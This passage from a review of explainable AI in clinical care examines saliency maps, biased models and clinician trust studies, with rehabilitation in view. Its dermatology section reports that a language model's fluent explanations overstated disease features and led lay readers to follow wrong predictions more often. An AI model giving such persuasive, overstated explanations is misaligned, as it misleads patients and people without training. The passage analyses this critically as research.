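The saliency maps were fairly good at confirming a visible shortcut. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map highlighting only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the sound network's maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer could wrongly conclude that a sound network was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

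Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps for images without the tag, which a developer unaware of the tag might examine. For three of the four methods, the similarity between maps from the faulty and sound networks was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the fault did change the maps. This is little help in practice, because the developer has no sound network for comparison, and a slightly different map of a hand doesn't suggest that the problem is a tag.

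The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been told about possible shortcuts and others had not. These are the median ratings of the faulty classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
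| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the classifier, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. A concept score measures how much the output depends on a concept, such as stripes, that a person has illustrated with examples. Someone must therefore think of a concept before its influence can be measured.

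*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some may be effective. However, software computes this measure from many explanations, so it could detect differences that a developer would miss by eye. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series. But movement shortcuts such as speed and sensor placement resemble the blurred background more than the tag, which is a reason to expect the same difficulty.

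Their shortcut score is easy to adapt to movement and requires no explanation method. An engineer can slow down recordings of healthy walkers or rotate the sensor's axes by ten degrees, then count how many the model now classifies as patients. The best safeguard against shortcuts that nobody has thought of is to test the model at another clinic, where the first clinic's habits are less likely to predict the diagnosis.

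### A network that barely used the left foot

An odd explanation can lead a developer to inspect the data. *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis* (Sadeghsalehi, 2025) describes networks that used attention to weight signals from four sensors, worn on the head, lower back and both feet. To tell stroke patients from healthy people, the network gave the right foot 77.4% of the weight and the left foot practically none. For hip osteoarthritis, the figures were 71.0% and 0.1%. These weights are odd because a clinician would normally compare both sides.

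Sadeghsalehi attributes this to the patients in the dataset. All 15 people with osteoarthritis in one hip had it on the right, and nearly all the stroke patients had weakness on the right side. If this is correct, the model could miss a patient whose left leg is weak.

Three problems cast doubt on the explanation for the stroke patients. The paper gives their sides as 47 right, 2 left and 0 ambidextrous, but "ambidextrous" describes which hand people prefer, not which side is weak. The numbers also add up to 49, although the paper lists only 47 stroke patients. Right-sided weakness should have made stroke easy to distinguish from Parkinson's disease, yet the network for that task gave the right foot 1.5% of the weight and the left foot 46.8%.

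The two feet may carry similar information, so each network could have come to rely on one of them by chance. The network that detected Parkinson's disease also relied more on the right foot, by 52.5% to 11.2%. Sadeghsalehi describes training one network per task, and the narrow confidence intervals reflect only which test recordings were averaged. Training each network ten times from different random starting values would show whether the preference is stable. The developer could also mirror the recordings, so that a weak right leg becomes a weak left leg, and check whether the network still detects the stroke.

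### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

Clinicians cannot retrain a model or mirror its data. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately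 biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well and 231 to see only the predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

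With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or slightly reduced accuracy. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without the model.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap showed this bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the highlighted areas were outside the lungs. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bones, realise that bones indicate age, and disregard the prediction.

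A therapist would need to reason in the same way if a map highlighted a patient's walking frame. She might assume the highlight reflects his poor balance, when the model actually gives a low score to everyone with a frame. She has an advantage over the clinicians in the experiment because she can ask the patient to repeat the movement.

The benefit of heatmaps with the standard model is also uncertain. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points more with heatmaps than without, and the two intervals overlap considerably. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

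Changing how the model presents its output may protect clinicians better than a heatmap. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and asked them to send either medical help or the police. Without AI, the men's race and religion had no measurable effect on the clinicians' decisions.

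Some clinicians then received advice from a model that was biased against African-American and Muslim men. When it recommended calling the police, their odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it recommended medical help. They were also more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither the flag nor the man's race or religion had a measurable effect on their decisions. Clinicians made some use of flags from an unbiased model. A rehabilitation system could similarly display "trunk moved 12 centimetres forward" instead of "reduce the difficulty of this exercise", though the experiment did not test treatment decisions.

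### Disagreement between explanations as a warning

Software might also warn clinicians about doubtful predictions. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Motion2Meaning*, propose using disagreement between two explanation methods for this purpose. Their network grades the severity of Parkinson's disease from the force under the left foot, in windows of 1,000 samples, or ten seconds. The software computes a Grad-CAM map and a layer-wise relevance propagation map and puts both on the same scale. It marks the moments where they differ by more than 0.5, merges these into regions, and reports

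discrepancy = samples in the marked regions / all samples in the window

The researchers tested this on 30 windows, of which the network had graded 24 correctly and six incorrectly. The average discrepancy was 7.45% for the wrong predictions and 1.56% for the correct ones, or about 75 and 16 samples in a window of 1,000. Elsewhere the paper gives these averages as 7.56% and 1.45%.

These figures are average discrepancies, not the share of predictions that triggered a warning, so they do not show how many errors a warning would catch. If five of the six wrong predictions had a discrepancy of 1.5% and the sixth had 37%, the average would still be about 7.4%, but only one would stand out.

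A clinic needs to know how often a warning appears for wrong predictions and how often it appears for correct ones. In the full test, the network was wrong about 11% of the time. Suppose, optimistically, that the warning appears for 80% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, 110 would be wrong and 890 correct. The warning would appear for 88 of the wrong predictions and 89 of the correct ones, so about half the warnings would be false alarms, and 22 errors would get no warning.

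The network's own probabilities might flag errors just as well. In the paper's example of a wrong prediction, the discrepancy was 6.5%, and the network's probability for its answer was only 46%. In the example of a correct prediction, the figures were 0.8% and 82%. Nguyen and colleagues do not report whether discrepancy catches errors that a low probability would miss. Discrepancy may also miss biased predictions, since both methods can agree on a shortcut.

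The system then prompts a language model to review the prediction using the discrepancy and some gait measurements. GPT-4o kept all 24 correct grades and corrected one of the six wrong ones. Llama 4 corrected two but changed a correct grade to a wrong one. With either model, 25 of the 30 grades were right, one more than without the review. The researchers simulated this process and have not yet tested it with clinicians.

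They also don't mention keeping each person's windows together when they divided the data. The 166 people contributed nearly 40 windows each on average, so a random split of the windows would put almost everyone in both the training and test data. The 11% error rate could then underestimate the error for new patients, and the difference in discrepancy might not hold for them either.

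## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' trust and decisions

An explanation can pass every check against the model and still not help the person who reads it. A therapist may skip it, misread it, or let it talk her out of a correct judgement. Only experiments with clinicians can show which of these happens, and very few have involved therapists.

### What a fair test compares

Clinicians who use an explained model receive its prediction and explanation together, so a study needs three conditions to separate the effects of the two: clinicians alone, clinicians with the prediction, and clinicians with both. For the 35 neurosurgeons mentioned earlier, most of the 6-point rise in accuracy came with the predictions, and saliency maps added only 0.8 points. Yet *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* lists the whole rise among the benefits of explanations.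 The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnostic performance, but some of that improvement probably came from the predictions.

The model must also be wrong some of the time. If it is always right, an explanation that only makes people follow it more will look helpful. Ideally, the share of wrong outputs would match the share in the clinic, because people who see many errors may start to distrust all of the model's outputs. But a realistic share leaves few errors to study. Suppose 12 therapists each judge 20 recordings per condition, and the model is wrong about four of them. That gives 48 decisions on wrong outputs in each condition. If therapists accept about half of these outputs, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, even if every decision is independent. Including more errors would make the estimate more precise, but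 the study would then be testing a model less accurate than any a clinic would buy.

Clinicians may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation, regardless of its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a good way to test this. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, again after seeing the model's dose, and again after seeing an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanation, and experts checked that the results were not plausible by accident. If shuffled explanations improve decisions as much as real ones, the improvement doesn't come from their content.

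Finally, researchers have to choose whether to measure an effect directly or ask participants about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that timed each decision and others that asked participants whether the AI had sped up or slowed down their work. Researchers face the same choice with trust and reliance.

### Agreement among therapists

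Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2021) used all three conditions in *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment*. Seven therapists from four rehabilitation centres watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth, reaching for an imaginary light switch and straightening the elbow. The therapists judged range of motion, smoothness and compensation in 15 videos per condition, and the researchers measured how well the therapists agreed with one another.

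| What therapists saw | Agreement (F1-score) |
|---|---|
| Video | 0.66 |
| Video and predicted scores | 0.69 |
| Video, predicted scores and analysis | 0.71 |

The analysis showed the three most important features for each patient, compared the affected arm with the other one, and plotted the paths of the joints. The overall rise from 0.66 to 0.71 was statistically significant, but about 60% of it came with the predicted scores alone. The further rise from 0.69 to 0.71 with the analysis was not significant (p = 0.18).

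Even this last step doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the analysis also gave therapists new measurements of the patient. Knowing that the affected elbow bends less than the other one is useful whether or not the model used that measurement. Adding a condition that shows the same type of chart for randomly chosen features would help separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the extra measurements.

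Agreement among therapists also doesn't show that their scores are accurate. Seven therapists would agree perfectly if they all copied the same wrong score, and the researchers did not report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

The therapists' comments are more encouraging. One noticed that the system had misjudged a patient who compensated by leaning forward, and could see why, because the analysis didn't list forward lean among the features. In a second experiment, five therapists used the analysis to add, remove or adjust features for individual patients. Their changes raised the F1-score from 0.83 to 0.91 for a model that combined a neural network with therapists' rules. However, the screen also showed them how much a change would improve the model's performance, so part of the gain may come from that hint rather than their clinical judgement.

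### Therapists who see wrong scores

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) studied what happens when the model is wrong. They recruited seven therapists, with an average of 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none. The participants assessed videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking.

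In one condition, participants saw the model's score and the three most influential features according to SHAP, on a chart comparing the patient's two arms. In the other, they also read counterfactuals for those features. Each condition included three correct outputs and five wrong ones. Participants first judged the video on their own, then saw the output and gave a final assessment.

| Result | SHAP features | SHAP features and counterfactuals |
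|---|---|---|
| Therapists' change in F1-score on wrong outputs | −8.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Students' change in F1-score on wrong outputs | −18.0 points | −14.0 points |
| Trust, all participants (out of 100) | 73.78 | 45.20 |
| Time per decision, therapists | 49 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Time per decision, students | 63 seconds | 80 seconds |

The changes are relative to the participants' own first assessments, so experienced therapists who had already made a judgement still moved towards wrong scores, though less than the students did. Counterfactuals reduced this shift. It is unknown whether the SHAP chart caused any of the shift, because no group saw the score without an explanation.

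Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals also helped people estimate the model's accuracy, since the trust score of 45.20 with counterfactuals is closer than the 73.78 without them to the 37.5% of outputs that were right. But participants rated how much they trusted the scores and analysis, not how many outputs they thought were right. Participants also found the counterfactual version more frustrating and less useful, and may have rated it lower for that reason. If the model had been right 90% of the time, a trust score of 45 would have looked like unjustified distrust. The experiment would need a second, more accurate model to show whether counterfactuals help people judge accuracy or just lower their trust.

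### How often the model has to be wrong

The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is the drop in wrong decisions of all types, 29 out of 136, and students account for 24 of the 29. It also hides a trade-off among the therapists, who accepted 11 fewer of the 35 wrong outputs with counterfactuals but rejected 6 more of the 21 right ones.

In the experiment this was a net gain of five correct decisions, because most of the outputs were wrong. For a model that is wrong in a share e of cases, the gain per decision is

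gain = e × 11/35 − (1 − e) × 6/21

At these rates, adding counterfactuals improves therapists' decisions only if the model is wrong in more than about 48% of cases. The model's F1-scores were 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation, which suggests that it is usually wrong far less often. If it were wrong 20% of the time, adding counterfactuals would lead therapists to accept about 6 fewer wrong outputs per 100 but reject about 23 more correct ones.

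At an error rate of 20%, a clinic might still find this trade-off worthwhile if accepting a wrong score were at least 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is conceivable for a score used to end a patient's therapy, but less so for one shown beside a video.

These calculations rest on very few decisions. If therapists had accepted three of the six right outputs they rejected, the break-even point would drop from 48% to 31%. The students' break-even point was 19%, because they accepted 28 fewer of 50 wrong outputs and rejected 4 more of 30 right ones. Therapists might also become less suspicious if they met fewer errors, but nobody has measured that. The 48% figure is therefore a weak basis for rejecting counterfactuals, but it does justify repeating the experiment with a realistic share of errors.

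### Measuring trust and reliance separately

Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford, whose definitions of trust and reliance appear at the start, measured both. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first without the model, then with its estimate, and then with its estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data.

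The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second fall was not statistically significant. To measure reliance, the researchers used

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a therapist expects a patient to reach 40 points on an arm test, a model forecasts 30, and she changes her estimate to 33, she has moved 7 of the 10 points toward the forecast, a weight of 0.7. The clinicians' average weight was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, again not a significant difference. Their agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which was not significant either. Their confidence in their own answers rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39. Practice may explain the rise, because everyone saw the explanations last,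 when they were judging the images for the third time.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell by up to 7.1 days, while four clinicians' errors grew by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful did tend to improve, so a clinic could get some indication of who benefits by asking staff after a trial whether the explanations helped. One clinician whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another considered proof of accuracy "as much explanation as I need".

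Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether each decision showed appropriate reliance, counting any move towards the model's estimate as relying on it. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant difference. This measure depends on the direction of a move, regardless of whether the new estimate is more accurate. Suppose the therapist in the example starts at 40, the model forecasts 30 and the patient reaches 36. Moving to 37 makes her estimate more accurate, but it counts as over-reliance because the model's forecast was further off than her first estimate.

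Other research on trust is similarly mixed. According to a review summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, explanations can raise clinicians' trust when they are clear and relevant, but can lower it or leave it unchanged when they are confusing or poorly suited to the task. Clinicians may also trust a tool for reasons unrelated to its explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed 14 intensive-care clinicians alerts for which two explanation methods gave different reasons. The clinicians did not see the disagreement as a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the scenarios was accurate, but at a bedside clinicians would have to decide what to do before knowing whether the alert was right.

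### Doctors and the public looking at skin

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), compared people with and without medical training. First, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the model was right about ten of them. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or an explanation by a language model.

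| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text made people follow the model more whether it was right or wrong, so it helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the model was right five times out of six, although the differences in overall accuracy between the formats were not statistically significant. The language model rarely invented signs of disease. More often it applied vague criteria, such as an asymmetrical shape, to features that were only partly present, and someone without training could not tell that the description was overstated.

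In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed many skin conditions from images. Without help, they were right on the first attempt only 11.5% of the time, and the model's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone produced the largest gain, 25.8 points, and the language model's text produced the smallest, 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an MIT news article, that clinicians performed best without an explanation. This is true of the averages, but the difference between the prediction alone and the text was not statistically significant.

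Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Another possible reason is that the doctors would have missed nearly nine in ten diagnoses anyway, so they had few right answers to lose when the model was wrong. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives some support to the expertise explanation, since the students were somewhat more likely than the doctors to be right only when the model was right. But this is an imperfect sign of deference, because someone who doesn't know the disease will also miss it when the model is wrong.

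The text did have one benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08). A therapist who knows which of her scores are doubtful can ask a colleague or repeat the test, so this better match could help even if her average accuracy stays the same.

### Three ways for a language model to answer

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues varied the form of the explanation. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, and every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

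The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with short answers. The group with lists was only 2.5 points more accurate than the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer, and 65% for the first item when it gave a list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format's advantage was no longer significant. It still had an advantage in a different analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The format probably helps, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

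Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations give little support to this:

| Format | Radiologists who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Short answer | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step argument | 30.4% |
| List of five | 80.0% |

The step-by-step explanation was much safer than the list but no safer than an answer with almost no explanation. Radiologists also followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses whose step-by-step explanation contained an error, so they seem to have judged the conclusion more than the reasoning. The percentages come from only a few cases with errors, and these cases differed between the formats.

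The result for lists matters for rehabilitation because a list of possible causes seems like a cautious way to explain a poor movement score. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can seem complete even when it isn't. A therapist who reads "weak shoulder, stiff elbow, poor balance, fatigue, pain" may not consider that the patient misunderstood the instruction.

### Why the results differ

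In most of these experiments, explanations changed how readily people followed the model, whether it was right or wrong. The calculation for counterfactuals works for any such change:

gain = (1 − e) × change in right outputs followed − e × change in wrong outputs followed

The table applies it to three studies. The radiologists' figures come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists who saw explanations scored 4.7 points higher on balanced accuracy than those who saw predictions alone. They followed more of the correct predictions (82.1% versus 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% versus 57.7%).

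| Comparison | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Decisions improve if the model is wrong in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chew: therapists, counterfactuals added to features | −29 points | −31 points | more than 48% of cases |
| Lee and Chew: students, counterfactuals added to features | −13 | −56 | more than 19% |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*: radiologists, explanation added to prediction | +10 | +7 | less than 58% |
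| Xu and colleagues: public, text added to prediction | +5 | +7 | less than 42% |

An explanation that helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones would increase acceptance of right outputs and reduce acceptance of wrong ones, which would be useful at any error rate. None of these four did both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. But a combined measure can rise when only one of its parts improves, so researchers should publish both parts.

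Much of the apparent conflict between studies therefore comes from differences in how accurate the models were. Lee and Chew showed participants mostly wrong outputs, so anything that made them more sceptical appeared to help. In the Oxford study, the model's error was 9.4 days compared with 23.5 for the clinicians on their own, and copying the model would have beaten the group's average in every condition. Too little reliance was the larger problem there, and with explanations it was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

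*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same for glaucoma referrals in a study of 87 optometrists. An earlier version, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), reports that optometrists using the model did worse than the model alone. Explanations did not markedly improve their performance and tended to make them accept more wrong recommendations.

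Expertise changes how people use an explanation. Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against it, while a non-expert may use the same text to form an opinion. This fits the smaller losses of the therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment. But clinicians may lack expertise in the specific task being tested. The Oxford sonographers normally measure a fetus on the screen and had no training in judging its age by eye, and the doctors in the skin experiment were not dermatologists.

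The format matters partly because some explanations are harder to doubt than others. Viewers have to work out what the bright area of a heatmap means, whereas a fluent paragraph states the conclusion for them. But the counterfactuals that made therapists more sceptical were also text, so putting an explanation in words doesn't by itself make people compliant. Those counterfactuals described what would have produced the opposite score, which may have prompted participants to consider that score.

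### The time an explanation takes

The therapists in Lee and Chew's study took 21 seconds longer per decision with counterfactuals. For someone who reviews 60 recordings a day, that adds 21 minutes.

Other studies found smaller delays or none. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared visual and written explanations in clinical decision support, the average decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 with both types. People spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, which suggests that errors did not make them stop and think. The Oxford clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists who gained 4.7 points were no slower.

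The optometrists who saw only the model's recommendation finished significantly faster than those who worked alone, but those who also saw explanations did not. A clinic that buys a system to save time should test it with the explanations switched on.

*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines explainable AI among ophthalmologists, considering efficiency, diagnostic accuracy, users' perceptions and fit with clinical work. It covers treatment as well as diagnosis, so it is closer to therapy than most studies of medical imaging. A therapist who has a score still has to choose the next exercise. An explanation that slows the scoring could save time overall if it made that choice easier, but a study that timed only the scoring would miss the saving.

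### A first judgement and some training

One common proposal is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to judge each image before or after seeing the model's suggestion. Everyone then had a second look, and final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Seeing the suggestion first increased the share of people who were right only when the model was right. The average increase was 8.4 points among the public, which was not significant after adjustment for other differences, and 19 points among doctors who read the language model's text. The researchers call this clear evidence for letting the human go first, but their accuracy results don't justify so strong a claim.

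The therapists in Lee and Chew's study also judged first, and wrong scores still swayed them. Yet judging first can make people resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

Sleep recordings are signals over time, like movement data, so a study of them is useful here. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight participants marked arousals, the brief awakenings that interrupt sleep. In some sessions they started from the model's marks, and in others they made their own marks first and then used the model to check them. Checking afterwards with explanations gave the most accurate counts, but it was slow, because explanations and checking afterwards each roughly doubled the median time. Six of the eight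 participants preferred to start with the model.

For the scores that matter most, such as those that decide whether a patient continues therapy, a rehabilitation clinic could have the therapist enter her own score before the software shows the model's. This order is slower, so for routine home exercises she might start from the model's scores and judge a random tenth of the recordings independently. The clinic could also use her saved first judgements to see how often she changes her mind, and in which direction.

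The effect of training is harder to assess because none of these experiments compared trained with untrained users. The Oxford clinicians received written instructions and demonstration videos, but none had used heatmaps for image analysis before, and several still found the explanations confusing. The researchers wonder whether better instruction would make people's responses more alike. Learning to read a chart is probably not enough, because someone can understand a SHAP chart and still accept a wrong score.

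A more promising exercise would have therapists practise on recordings with known answers, including some the model gets wrong, and show them the answer after each decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists feedback on the system's performance among the factors linked to well-judged trust. With enough examples, a therapist might learn that the model overlooks forward lean, or that it is unreliable when a patient wears a brace. The therapists who worked with Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues noticed unprompted that the model's predictions matched their own judgement less well for compensation than for range of motion, and they spent longer on the analysis of compensation. A clinic could measure whether such habits lead to fewer mistakes by testing therapists on a fresh set of recordings a few weeks later.

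### From images to therapy

The findings about people without medical training may transfer most directly to rehabilitation, because patients who exercise at home are in a similar position. A patient who reads that her "shoulder rises too early" has no therapist beside her and may be unable to see the movement herself. If she responds like the public in the skin experiment, fluent text will help her when the model is right but mislead her more than a bare score would when it is wrong. Developers of home systems should test how patients respond to written feedback on wrong scores before releasing it.

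Results from radiologists and other doctors are a weaker guide to what therapists will do, because no laboratory test can confirm a movement score as it can a melanoma. The two therapists who labelled the videos for Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues agreed at an F1-score of only about 0.79. Lee and Chew decided which outputs were wrong by comparing them with one therapist's labels. Another experienced therapist might defend some of those outputs, so a participant who accepted one was not necessarily relying on the model too much. Future studies could use labels from several therapists and analyse the disputed recordings separately.

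The therapists in both experiments could only watch videos. In a clinic, a therapist who doubts a compensation score can also examine the patient. An explanation that points to the trunk could help just by prompting her to examine it, even if it would not have changed her mind about a video. Experiments with recordings may therefore underestimate the benefit of such explanations.

These experiments may also underestimate the harm explanations can do. A radiologist's decision about a scan usually ends with the report, while a therapist may treat the same patient with the same model every week for months. If the model consistently misclassifies a stiff elbow as a habit of leaning, a convincing explanation could lead the therapist to choose the wrong exercise each time. The therapist could equally learn to recognise the mistake after seeing it repeatedly. The experiments were too short to show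 which is more likely, and none measured whether patients recovered better. A rehabilitation trial could measure recovery by randomly assigning patients to therapists who see scores alone or scores with explanations, then comparing arm function, the exercises chosen and the therapists' time after several months.
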